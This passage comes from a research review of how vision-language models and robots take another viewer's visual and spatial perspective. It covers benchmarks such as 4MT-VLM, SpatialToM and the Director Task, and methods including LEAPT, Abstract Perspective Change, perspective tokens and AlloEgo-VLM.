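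These gaps are large, but Cai and colleagues define perspective taking broadly enough to include matching views from different camera positions, which may not require the model to adopt the frame of another person or object. They also found that GPT-5 had reached human level in estimating sizes and distances and in judging how objects are arranged within the camera's view, so a general weakness in spatial reasoning doesn't explain its low scores on changes of viewpoint.

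### How coarse a model's internal map is

A model might fail to judge a scene from another position because it has no map of the scene that doesn't depend on the viewer's position, or because its map is too imprecise. Frey (2026) tried to measure how precise such maps are in *4MT-VLM*, using a version of the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to detect problems with memory for places. The model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then has to find the same landscape among four pictures, all taken from the same new direction and with different lighting and weather.

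The test measures how different two landscapes are by turning one until its peaks line up with the other's as closely as possible, then averaging the distances that remain:

D = min over φ of (1/K) Σ |R(φ)pₖ − qₖ|

K is the number of peaks, pₖ and qₖ are the positions of peak k in the two landscapes, and R(φ) rotates the first landscape by an angle φ. If D is 0, the two landscapes have the same layout. In the hardest version, the closest wrong option typically had a D of 6.8 metres.

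Sixteen models and one person answered the same 100 questions, 20 for each change of viewpoint. Guessing gives 25%.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| All 16 models | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape when the viewpoint stayed the same, so changes in weather alone did not cause errors. It failed to recognise most of them as soon as the camera moved. The models' combined accuracy was lowest at 135°, where it fell below chance, and partly recovered at 180°. Frey suggests that the models compare the new picture with something like a mirror image of the old one, which works better for a half-turn than for smaller turns. These results resemble those from Rotating Figure, although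 this test involves no other viewer. With 20 questions at each angle, a single model's score can easily be off by 10 points or more.

Larger models were better at recognising the landscape but not at accounting for the new viewpoint. Between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% when the camera stayed in place and fell from 29% to 20% when it moved. Changing the prompt didn't help either. The 32-billion-parameter version stayed below chance with all six instructions Frey tried, including one to rotate the scene mentally and one to imagine it from above.

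A later version of the test used wrong options that differed more from the correct landscape, typically by 31.4 metres. On questions with a changed viewpoint, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 39% to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 31% to 55%. None of the open-weight models tested on this version improved reliably. Frey concludes that the two stronger models have a map, but that it is too coarse to distinguish similar places.

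The improvement shows that these models retain some information about the layout, because only the wrong options changed. It is less clear whether that information amounts to a map. A model could rule out a very different landscape if it retained only the fact that two peaks stood close together and the others far apart. The distances in metres are also hard to generalise, because they describe the simulated landscapes and a model receives only pictures of them. A map precise enough for one landscape might be too coarse for another with the peaks closer together.

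When the person chose wrongly, they usually picked the option closest in layout to the correct one (10 of 14 errors). When the models chose wrongly, they picked the nearest, middle and furthest options about equally often. The models also tended to fail on the same questions as one another, more than on those the person found hard. With only one person, we can't tell how typical this is. But mixing up similar places is evidence that a person has roughly the right layout in mind, and the models' errors don't provide that evidence.

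### GPT-6 and later Claude models

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 include newer models. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (October 2026) tests 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on spatial questions meant for robots. Several of the open-weight models did no better than guessing on questions about direction that required combining several frames of a recording. The benchmark tests general spatial understanding, so its results are only weak evidence of how well models take someone else's view.

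*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) addresses perspective taking much more directly. It tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,172 questions about simulated homes, in which the model sees what one agent sees and has to reason about another. Visual and spatial judgements have separate tasks. For example, a model may have to pick the one object blocked from the other agent's view, or work out left and right from that agent's position. Other tasks cover what an agent could see at different moments, what it has learned, and how to guide it.

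The models' accuracy across the benchmark was 61.1% when they worked from images and 87.1% when they received exact records of the physical scene and events. The records eliminated about two-thirds of the errors, so much of the difficulty was in extracting the facts from the images. The remaining errors included mistakes about where things were and when, and about what another agent could be certain of. These totals combine questions about sight and position with questions about belief and joint action, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is still worse at judging what is to another agent's left than at judging what that agent can see.

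## Methods that give robots and models another viewpoint

In SpatialToM, models made far fewer errors when they received exact records of the scene instead of images. Robot builders used this approach long before vision-language models existed. They gave the robot a 3D model of its surroundings and had it calculate what a person could see. Later methods learn the calculation from examples or combine it with a vision-language model. They differ in whether they supply information about visibility, location, appearance or a combination.

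### Robots that calculate what a person sees

A robot that uses explicit geometry tracks the objects around it and each person's position and facing direction. It applies the visibility test and the change of frame from the earlier sections to produce a separate list of facts for each person, such as "jar 3 is visible" and "jar 3 is to the left".

*Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human–Robot Interaction* (Liu, Xiao and Chen, 2022) describes several systems that give robots another viewpoint. In 2005, Trafton and colleagues made a robot named Coyote capable of Level 1 visual perspective taking, using a reasoning program, Polyscheme, to account for both the person's perspective and the robot's. Rachid Alami's group used a person's perspective to plan a robot's tasks (2008), to resolve ambiguous requests (2010) and to describe how objects are related from each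 perspective (2011).

Fischer and Demiris (2016) gave a robot both processes that Michelon and Zacks had proposed for people. The robot traced a line of sight for Level 1. For Level 2, it rotated a point cloud, a set of 3D points that represents the surfaces in a scene.

A visibility test covers only the present moment, so a robot also needs a record of what each person has seen. Alami's group added this belief tracking in 2014. In the simplest version, the robot keeps a list of object locations for each person and updates an entry only when that person can see the object, or can see that it is gone. If a robot watched the false-belief test with the chocolate, its own list would change when someone moved the chocolate, but the list it keeps for the boy would not, so it could predict that he would look in the old place.

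With an explicit geometric model of a scene, a robot can calculate what is visible from another position and where objects are relative to it. It can also work out how the scene looks from there by rendering it from that position. This works in any scene the robot can model accurately, but the robot will get the wrong answer if its model omits a screen that blocks the view or has the other agent facing the wrong way. *Towards Embodied Cognition in Robots via Spatially Grounded Synthetic Worlds* (Currie, Migno and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as effective in constrained environments but often too inflexible for everyday work with people.

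### Robot dogs that describe a rolling ball

Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, measured how much a change of frame contributes to communication. They used two Sony robot dogs, controlled by software agents that began with no words at all. Each round went as follows:

1. The dogs walked around until each could see both an orange ball and the other dog.
2. An experimenter pushed the ball a short way with a stick, and each dog recorded where it started and stopped.
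3. One agent described the movement in a way that distinguished it from earlier ones, inventing a word if it had none that fitted.
4. The round succeeded if the other agent knew all the words and the description picked out the latest movement.

| Condition | Successful rounds |
|---|---|
| Both agents use the same camera | about 90% |
| Each uses its own dog's camera, with no change of frame | under 10% |
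| Each uses its own dog's camera and also calculates the other's view | about 90% |

In the last condition, the speaker did not say whose perspective it had used, so the hearer tried both. This gave each description two chances to fit, and a round could succeed even if the hearer chose the wrong perspective. The 90% may therefore overstate how often the agents understood each other, but such a large improvement is hard to explain by luck alone.

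In another experiment, speakers could also say whose perspective they were using. The agents invented words for this, much like "my" in "my left", and hearers then had to change frames of reference far less often. The agents succeeded slightly less often at first because they had more to learn, but they caught up over more rounds.

Changing the frame of reference gave the robot dogs only location. They signalled to each other when they could see the ball, so neither had to calculate what the other could see. Their estimates of each other's views were also inaccurate, but this did little harm because most words covered broad categories such as "ends on the right".

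### Robots that choose whose left to use

A robot that can calculate both its own left and its listener's still has to choose which to use. To find out what people do, Liu and colleagues asked 130 people to tell a partner across a table which object to pick up. The results table shows whose frame of reference they used, broken down by what they used to locate the object.

| Located by | Speaker's frame | Listener's frame | An object's own frame | Compass directions | Phrases |
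|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker ("on my left") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21 |
| The listener ("on your right") | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 98 |
| Something with a front, such as a toy car | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 0.5% | 200 |
| Something without a front, such as a block | 67% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 144 |

The robot uses these figures to estimate how likely a listener is to pick the right object:

chance of understanding = sum of p(f) over every frame f in which the description fits the target

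Here p(f) is the chance that the listener uses frame f, and the description must fit only one object in each frame. Suppose the robot says "the object in front of the square", which refers to one object in the listener's frame and a different one in the robot's. If the listener uses their own frame with probability 0.6 and the robot's with probability 0.4, the robot will succeed at most 60% of the time. It would do better to describe the object's position relative to a toy car, because people mostly agree on which frame to use for cars.

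In a test with 72 people, listeners picked the right object almost 80% of the time, more often than when the robot always used its own frame, always used the listener's or chose at random. The figures for p(f) come from speakers, though, and listeners may interpret phrases differently. They are also averages, whereas many of Loy and Demberg's listeners consistently favoured one side, so a robot could probably do better by learning each partner's habits. The method supplies only location, and Liu and colleagues tested it on the same kind of tabletop scene that the preferences came from.

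### Predicting a view from partial information

Explicit geometry can't tell a robot what is on a screen that faces away from it. Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a model to consider the possibilities. LEAPT takes the robot's camera images and the person's position and direction, and then:

1. estimates the state of the part of the scene that the robot can see;
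2. samples a possible state for the part that it can't see;
3. generates a picture of the whole scene from the two;
4. predicts what the person would see in that scene;
5. runs the predicted view through a version of the robot's own model to estimate what the person believes.

Repeating these steps produces a range of possible views and beliefs. In one simulated task, a person looks at one of six objects on a screen that the robot can't see. At first, LEAPT's predictions cover all six objects. When the person says that the object is brown, the predictions narrow to a brown cabinet and a brown table. When the person adds that it is a table, only one object remains. LEAPT can therefore represent that the person knows which object is on the screen even when the robot does not.

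LEAPT made better predictions than two simpler learned models on most measures across three simulated tasks. In a false-belief task, a person saw a drill in one of two boxes and walked away, and the robot then sometimes switched the boxes. The simpler models failed to predict the person's outdated belief. On the screen task, however, the simpler models did better once the person had fully identified the object, because LEAPT's predictions remained too spread out.

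LEAPT also performed best with 12 people in virtual reality, but this is weaker evidence that it can predict what people believe. The researchers scored its predictions against what each person had told the robot, so the test measured how well LEAPT interpreted people's words. For example, if someone said they saw a table, the prediction that counted as correct was an equal chance of every kind of table, even though the person could see exactly which kind it was.

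LEAPT predicts an image of how the scene looks from another viewpoint, which also shows what is visible from there. The researchers trained it separately for each task, using recordings that included complete views of the scene, and tested it on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether it would work in an unfamiliar room.

### Rebuilding the scene for a vision-language model

Lee, Je and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, returned to explicit geometry, but had ready-made vision models estimate the layout from a single picture. Their method, Abstract Perspective Change, takes a picture and a question, such as whether a dog is on a man's left or right. It works as follows:

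1. The vision-language model lists the objects in the question.
2. Other models find each object in the picture and estimate its distance and the direction it faces.
3. The vision-language model identifies whose perspective the question is about, and a program converts every position to that frame.
4. The program gives the vision-language model the new positions, either as coordinates or as a simple drawing from the other's position. In the drawing, each object is a coloured cube of the same size, and the question changes to match, for example to "Is the red box on the left or right?"

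The table shows how this affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from 2025.

| Scenes | Question | Model alone | With coordinates | With drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | Left or right? | 43% | 89% | 90% |
| | Which is closer? | 74% | 96% | 94% |
| | Visible? | 51% | 71% | 90% |
| | Which does it face? | 43% | 62% | 88% |
| Photographs | Left or right? | 35% | 72% | 73% |
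| | Visible? | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| | Which does it face? | 53% | 61% | 66% |

An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every order of the options. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25% on questions with two options, but the paper gives 50% as the score for guessing.

Swapping left and right can't explain these large gains. In another test with views from 20 angles, ordinary models judged left and right well when the camera and the other viewer faced the same way, but got worse as the angle between them grew. With Abstract Perspective Change, accuracy stayed high at every angle.

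The "visible" questions are a limited test of visibility. The computer-generated test scenes contained only a viewer and one other object, and the researchers adapted the questions about photographs from ones about front and behind. Lee and colleagues explain in their appendix that the method treats an object as out of view if it is not in front of the viewer. It rebuilds only the objects mentioned in the question, so an unmentioned screen is missing from the drawing. In the jar scene, a question about jar 4 alone would produce a drawing with the jar in plain view. Abstract Perspective Change therefore shows where objects are relative to a viewer, including which are in front, but doesn't reliably show which ones the viewer can see. It also doesn't capture how they look to the viewer, because a cube can't show whether a numeral looks like a 6 or a 9.

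Most of the remaining left-right errors in the computer-generated scenes came from misjudging which way something faced. Giving the method the correct facing directions raised accuracy from 90% to 97%, while giving it only the correct positions raised accuracy to 92%. The method needs no training on the scenes it is used for, and it also works on photographs, though with smaller gains.

A more obvious approach is to generate a realistic picture of what the other viewer sees. Lee and colleagues tried two programs that do this. With the pictures from these programs, the model scored only 60% and 32% on left-right questions about the computer-generated scenes. The pictures were often too noisy to be useful, and each question took more than four minutes, compared with about 17 seconds for Abstract Perspective Change.

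### When the model has to operate the tool

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a program that could rotate 3D objects and return pictures of them. The model had to look at a stack of cubes and pick which of three other stacks was not a rotated copy of it. Random guessing gets 33% right, and people get about 79%.

| Condition | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
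|---|---|
| No tool | 50% |
| Tool turns the objects as the model instructs | 50–62.5% |
| Same, with advice to view each object through a full turn | 52.5% |
| Tool can also reset every object to a standard position | 85–97.5% |

There were only 40 problems, and without the reset the model solved at most five more than it did with no tool. The reset helped much more, but it made matching stacks look identical, so the model only had to compare pictures.

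The model had trouble choosing turns and interpreting their results. When Hayashi and Hirata asked it to turn one object to match another, it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. It identified the direction of a 15° turn in only one of six examples. In Abstract Perspective Change, by contrast, a program does the whole conversion and the model only has to read the result.

The GPT-5.2 study shows that access to a tool is not enough, but it leaves open whether tools can help with perspective taking. It tested object rotation, which people seem to handle differently from a change of viewpoint, and none of its questions involved another viewer.

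### Training a model to write down positions and directions

Outside programs add time and can fail, so some researchers have tried to train the vision-language model to do the conversion itself. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) added new tokens to LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The new tokens stand for positions and directions in the picture. The model learned first to produce them and then to use them to answer questions about left and right.

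The method uses two kinds of tokens. "Embodiment tokens" give the positions of a person's shoulders and hips, followed by one of eight directions. "Rotation tokens" give the position of each object and one of ten directions, so they also work for animals and chairs.

The direction in the embodiment tokens is less informative than it appears. It comes from the slope of the line between the shoulders in the picture:

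θ = atan2(−Δy, Δx)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the left shoulder to the right one, with Δy measured downwards. When a standing person turns, both shoulders stay at about the same height. With the camera at eye level, Δy is therefore close to 0 and θ is close to either 0° or 180°. The angle then shows little more than whether the person is facing away from the camera or towards it. This is enough to determine when a model should swap left and right, but not what it should do when someone faces sideways.

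To check whether the tokens themselves mattered, Leonard and Murray also trained versions of the model on the same information in ordinary words. The table gives average accuracy for answers with and without written reasoning.

| Test | Original | Embodiment tokens | Same in words | Rotation tokens | Same in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes, figure turned against the viewer | 0% | 95% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
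| Toy-brick scenes | 52% | 85% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Photographs of one person | 29–31% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| Photographs from 3DSRBench | 40% | 54% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

Training clearly helped, and some of the gain carried over from photographs of people to toy figures, animals and furniture. But the new tokens were not consistently better than words. The researchers conclude that a model needs dedicated tokens to overcome egocentric bias fully, but their results suggest that most of the benefit comes from learning to use positions and directions, whether expressed in tokens or words.

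The overall scores also obscure a drop in accuracy on photographs of one person facing the same way as the viewer, from 83% to 58% with embodiment tokens and from 80% to 65% with rotation tokens. These were the easy cases, because the model could answer from its own view. The trained model may have learned to swap left and right too often, although only about a dozen photographs were of this kind.

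The tokens encode only left-right location, not depth, so the model can't use them to work out whether something blocks a person's view.

### Training a model to state both frames

In AlloEgo-VLM (August 2026), Chen and colleagues addressed a different problem, that of questions with an unspecified frame of reference. They trained models to give both answers, one in the camera's frame and one in the frame of the reference object, such as the sofa in "right of the sofa".

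The researchers began with about 500 pictures. GPT-4o drafted a description of each, other programs corrected the positions in the image, and people corrected the rest, especially the directions from the reference object. The researchers then trained a model on these examples, used it to describe more pictures, checked its answers and trained it again. After five rounds they had about 4,000 examples.

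GPT-4o scored answers about 1,000 new pictures from 1 to 10 for how closely they matched the correct ones. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 4.5 to 8.2 for the camera's frame of reference and from 2.7 to 6.3 for the object's. Detailed instructions without training raised them only to 5.4 and 4.2. Because the scores measure similarity, they don't show how often the model got left and right correct.

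In a more direct test, a simulated robot had to find objects in an office and a hospital from requests such as "find the plant right of the sofa", with ten attempts for each kind of reference object. An attempt succeeded if the robot found the target on the reference object's own right or left, except when the reference object was a table, which has no front.

| Reference object | Qwen2.5-VL | With detailed instructions | AlloEgo-VLM |
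|---|---|---|---|
| Table, no front | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Chair facing the robot | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Chair facing left | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Person facing the robot | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Wheelchair facing away | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 57% | 52% | 78% |

AlloEgo-VLM improves on the original model only for objects and people that face the robot. For the wheelchair, which faces the same way as the robot, the original model succeeded every time and AlloEgo-VLM only half the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wheelchair's direction is hard to see from behind. But as with the perspective tokens, the results would also fit a model that swaps left and right too often. More tests with objects at intermediate angles could help separate the two explanations.

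Speakers in Liu and colleagues' study used an object's own frame for 90.5% of phrases about things with a front, so it is reasonable to treat "right of the sofa" as the sofa's own right. AlloEgo-VLM gives locations in both the object's frame and the viewer's. Its training carried over to simulated rooms with furniture but much less well to people, which is a serious limitation for a robot that has to work with them.

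### Scenes with exact positions

People had to correct many of AlloEgo-VLM's training examples because programs often misjudged directions. In a computer-generated scene, the exact position and direction of everything are already known. Currie and colleagues propose using such scenes to train vision-language models in three steps. The model would estimate the object's position and orientation relative to the camera, do the same for another agent, and combine the two:

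T(object from agent) = T(agent from camera)⁻¹ × T(object from camera)

Each T is a four-by-four matrix that stores a position and an orientation. The inverse converts from the camera's frame to the agent's, so the calculation is the earlier change of frame with the object's orientation included. It would give location and some of the information needed for appearance, such as which way up a numeral is for the agent. Visibility would also require a test for barriers.

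The published dataset covers only a small part of the first step. Each scene shows a single cube in a fixed orientation, viewed from above by a camera whose height varies. A model could learn from these scenes to estimate how far away the cube is, but not to convert to another agent's frame, because the scenes contain no other agent. Currie and colleagues did not train a model on the dataset, so its effect on perspective taking is unknown.

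## Whether artificial agents act on what a partner sees

A model can correctly identify which jars its partner sees and still hand over one the partner can't see. In most of the tests described so far, the model answers direct questions about another viewpoint. In the Director Task, it responds to a request, and the partner's viewpoint matters only because it changes which response is right.

### Hidden objects and reversed sides

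Prunty and colleagues gave a version of the Director Task to the same four OpenAI models they had tested with the rotating figure. As in the human version, the director stands on the other side of a four-by-four grid and can't see into some of the cells. The director asks for an object, such as the topmost star, and the model answers with the position of a cell.

On some trials, a hidden object also fits the description, so the model has to rule it out. On some trials, the director asks for the "leftmost" or "rightmost" object "from my point of view", so the model has to reverse left and right. "Topmost" and "bottommost" need no reversal. The table shows how often the models chose correctly, averaged over picture and text versions of the grids. The last row is calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

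| What the model has to do | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63% | 62% | 94% | 97% |
| Rule out hidden objects | 20% | 15% | 39% | 51% |
| Reverse left and right | 1% | 29% | 19% | 97% |
| Both | 3% | 12% | 6% | 25% |

Hidden objects reduced o3's accuracy by almost half, while reversing left and right did not reduce it. Both reduced o4-mini's accuracy, the reversal more so. o4-mini could find the leftmost object when no reversal was needed, scoring 95% when the director said "from your point of view".

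To find the director's left, o3 only needed to swap left and right, because the director always stands opposite. It also scored 97% when the director said "from your point of view", so it did not swap every time, but a rule about when to swap would be enough to explain this. The results therefore don't establish that visual and spatial perspective taking are separate capacities in these models, or that o3 is good only at the spatial one.

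The ranking of the two models also reverses between tasks. When the rotating figure faced the viewer, o4-mini judged left and right better than o3, although the same swap would have worked there. A general ability to take a spatial perspective should have helped the same model in both tasks.

In the text versions, a label marks every cell that the director can't see into, so a model needs little geometry to rule out hidden objects and can just skip those cells. Average accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% when a hidden object fitted the description. With pictures, it fell from 74% to 29%. Accuracy fell sharply even without pictures, so misreading them can't be the main reason for the drop.

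Reversing sides alone did not lower o3's accuracy, so if its two judgements succeeded or failed independently, its accuracy with both demands should have stayed near 51%, but it fell to about 25%. The pattern looks more like two shortcuts, one for swapping sides and one for skipping covered cells, that the models apply unreliably and have trouble combining.

### Correct reports and wrong moves

A wrong choice in this task could mean that the model misjudged what the director sees, or that it judged this correctly but didn't use it when choosing. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They showed nine models twelve scenes of coloured blocks on a table, with a partition hiding one block from a director on the far side. If the partition hides the largest of three blocks and the director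 says "move the largest block to the right", the model should move the medium one.

The researchers asked in separate prompts which blocks the director could see and which block the model should move. In a third prompt, they asked both questions, starting with what the director could see. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12, each decided by a majority of three attempts.

| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after first saying what the director sees |
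|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

The models chose the hidden block on 78% of the trials that asked only for a move. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 12 of the 13 correct answers, so the average accuracy of 12% doesn't reflect how any single model performed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most models can represent the director's view but don't use it when they act.

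To check that the models recognised the blocks and understood "largest", the researchers removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table. All seven retested models then chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12, which rules out a basic problem with the pictures or the words. We still can't tell how the models understood the request, because a model that always picks the largest or smallest block in its own view would pass both checks.

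The paper also compares the models with people by subtracting the score for moving from the score for seeing, which is a poor measure of resemblance. The models' average gap is 0.59, compared with about 0.44 for adults, and the researchers say that the models err like children. But Kimi K2.6 has almost the same gap as the adults, 0.42, even though it never moved the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes and has a gap of 0.

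### How a question about the director changes the choice

Many tests ask a model what a partner sees and then, in the same prompt, ask it to act. A correct answer followed by a wrong action suggests that the model can't use what it knows, but only if the question itself didn't affect the action. Guo and colleagues point out this assumption and published a test of it in October 2026.

Their 160 main scenes each show three or four numbered cubes, with a partition that hides the largest from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to say which number it will move. The researchers wrote prompts in pairs. One prompt asks only about the move, while the other first asks which blocks the director can see. Everything else is the same, character for character. Each model answered each prompt five times per scene, for 800 replies, and

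effect of asking = share of hidden-block choices when asked − share when not asked

The second prompt of the pair is needed to tell whether a wrong move came from the model or from the question. The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block. For the last column, the models were asked about the director's view and also told that the director doesn't know about hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones.

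| Model | Not asked what the director sees | Asked first | Asked first, with the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
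| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

Asking raised choices of the hidden block by 12 to 88 points on the six GPT models, with the largest increase on GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra chose the correct block in 91% of replies when nobody asked, so researchers who always asked first would wrongly conclude that it almost never acts on the director's view. Asking had no detectable effect on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B.

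The models' reports of what the director could see were mostly correct. They were about as accurate when the second question asked which block the director *meant*, yet with that question, asking about visibility raised hidden-block choices by at most 4 points. Having to answer an extra question can't explain the effect either, since asking how many blocks were on the table raised those choices by at most 5 points. The effect also appeared when the visibility question came after the request, with three GPT models choosing the hidden block 19 to 63 points more often.

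Guo and colleagues suggest that after answering a question about the director's view, a model interprets "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. They compare this to surveys in which people describe their relationship and then rate their life as a whole. If an interviewer introduces the two questions together, people tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it.

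Other wordings support this explanation. When the researchers asked which number the director *wanted* the model to move, hidden-block choices fell by 12 to 76 points. They rose on four models when the researchers asked which number was on the block that "you will move". Qwen3.8-27B also returns its written reasoning, in which it picked the largest block in its own view in 39% of cases after the visibility question, compared with 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 replies where it chose the hidden block after the question, its reasoning described that block as one the director couldn't see. This fits the results of the rewordings, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

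A misunderstanding of this kind is still a failure to help. If a director asks for the largest block and the model moves one the director has never seen, it matters little to the director whether the model ignored their view or misread the question. But the paired prompts show that the failure need not come from an inability to use the director's view.

### Stating what the director means

The added statement in the table almost eliminated replies that gave a correct report but chose a hidden block. These made up 11 to 83% of the six GPT models' replies without the statement and less than 1% with it, on every model tested. Either half of the statement helped on its own, but less reliably. When the prompt said only that the director didn't know about hidden blocks, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a correct report but chose a hidden block in 16% of replies.

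The statement in the prompt also leaves the model with less to infer than a listener normally has about what a speaker knows and refers to. The model only has to work out which blocks the partition hides and choose the largest of the others.

The GPT models sometimes ruled out the hidden block but still chose the wrong one. With the statement, they chose the correct block in 53 to 96% of replies, and most of the remaining choices went to the visible block with the largest *number* painted on it. "Largest" can also mean largest in the director's view, where a cube with edge e at distance d takes up an angle of about 2 arctan(e/2d), so a small cube nearby can look larger than a big one further away. This happened in 19 of the 160 scenes, but the main results held when the researchers excluded those scenes.

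GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even though the prompt asked about visibility first and didn't include the statement. The researchers never tested Astra without the visibility question, but the question can hardly have raised an error rate this low. So in this simple scene, at least one recent model reliably avoids objects that its partner can't see. The test didn't involve left and right, because the largest block is the same from every seat.

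### Why the two studies found opposite effects

Asking what the director sees raised the share of correct moves from 12% to 59% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but lowered it for all six GPT models in the later study. Guo and colleagues note that the studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and that they can't tell from their data which difference matters.

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. After the visibility question, it moved the correct block 83% of the time in the first study (10 of 12) and 80% in the second. Without the question, it scored 0% in the first study and 93% in the second. The model's results therefore differ between the studies mainly when the question is left out. From those starting scores, it could only improve in the first study and had little room to improve in the second.

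Reasoning may explain the different starting points. The first study's main results were obtained without chain-of-thought, so the models didn't write out their reasoning before answering. In the second study, all the models reasoned at medium effort. A model that has to answer immediately may not work out the director's view unless a question prompts it to. A model that reasons first can work it out anyway, so the question doesn't help and may be misread. Consistent with this explanation, the first study also reports that reasoning improved the performance of several of its models. Running the same paired prompts with and without reasoning would test the explanation directly.

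Zhang and colleagues asked about seeing and moving in separate prompts, so the visibility question can't have caused their 12% figure. But the GPT-5.5 results make it hard to treat that figure as a stable measure of whether models can act on what a partner sees.

### Deciding what a partner needs to hear

The model answers a director's request once, but in longer joint tasks, agents move around, see different things and have to decide what to tell one another. The studies below all tested this with teams made up only of AI agents, and none included GPT-6.

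In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), teams of language models carry out household tasks in a simulated 3D home. Most of the 300 tasks have three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and holds private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. Agents can send only a few messages, and in more than half of the tasks some agents can't message each other.

An agent counts as knowing a fact if it has observed it or been told it by a teammate. K stands for "knows", so if φ is the fact that the fridge is open, K_B(φ) means agent B knows it is open, and K_C(K_B(φ)) means agent C knows that B knows. A message can therefore replace seeing. The agent who receives it doesn't have to infer anyone's view, but the sender has to work out who hasn't seen the fridge and whether they need to know it is open.

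The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information. They measured whether teams completed the tasks, and separately asked each agent at the end what another agent knew. The table shows average success per attempt for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Questions on standard tasks | Hard tasks completed | Questions on hard tasks |
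|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models tested completed any hard task on all three attempts, but they averaged 45.0% on questions about those tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what teammates know but can't reliably act on it. This comparison uses the strictest measure for action and a more lenient one, an average, for reporting. When action is also averaged, the models completed about 5% of hard tasks, still far below 45%.

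The gap between answering questions and completing tasks is harder to interpret because it is absent from the standard tasks, where the seven models averaged about 19% on both. Gemini Flash scored higher on completing those tasks than on answering the questions. A team can succeed without every agent having correct beliefs, because only the physical result counts. The researchers created the hard tasks by giving a task-writing program more examples of tasks that earlier models had failed, so the low completion rate is partly a result of how the tasks were made. The questions about the hard tasks also seem to have been easier, since every model scored higher on them than on the questions about the standard tasks.

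The researchers read through 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. These agents needed to track what each partner had seen and could do, much like the robots that keep a separate list of facts for each person. The researchers didn't test the agents with better knowledge of their partners, so the study can't show how much that knowledge would help.

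### When better messages don't build a better tower

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) makes the differences in view more explicitly spatial. Three directors must guide a builder in stacking blocks on a three-by-three board. Each director sees one wall of the finished structure, and the builder sees only the current board and the directors' messages. All of this information comes as text.

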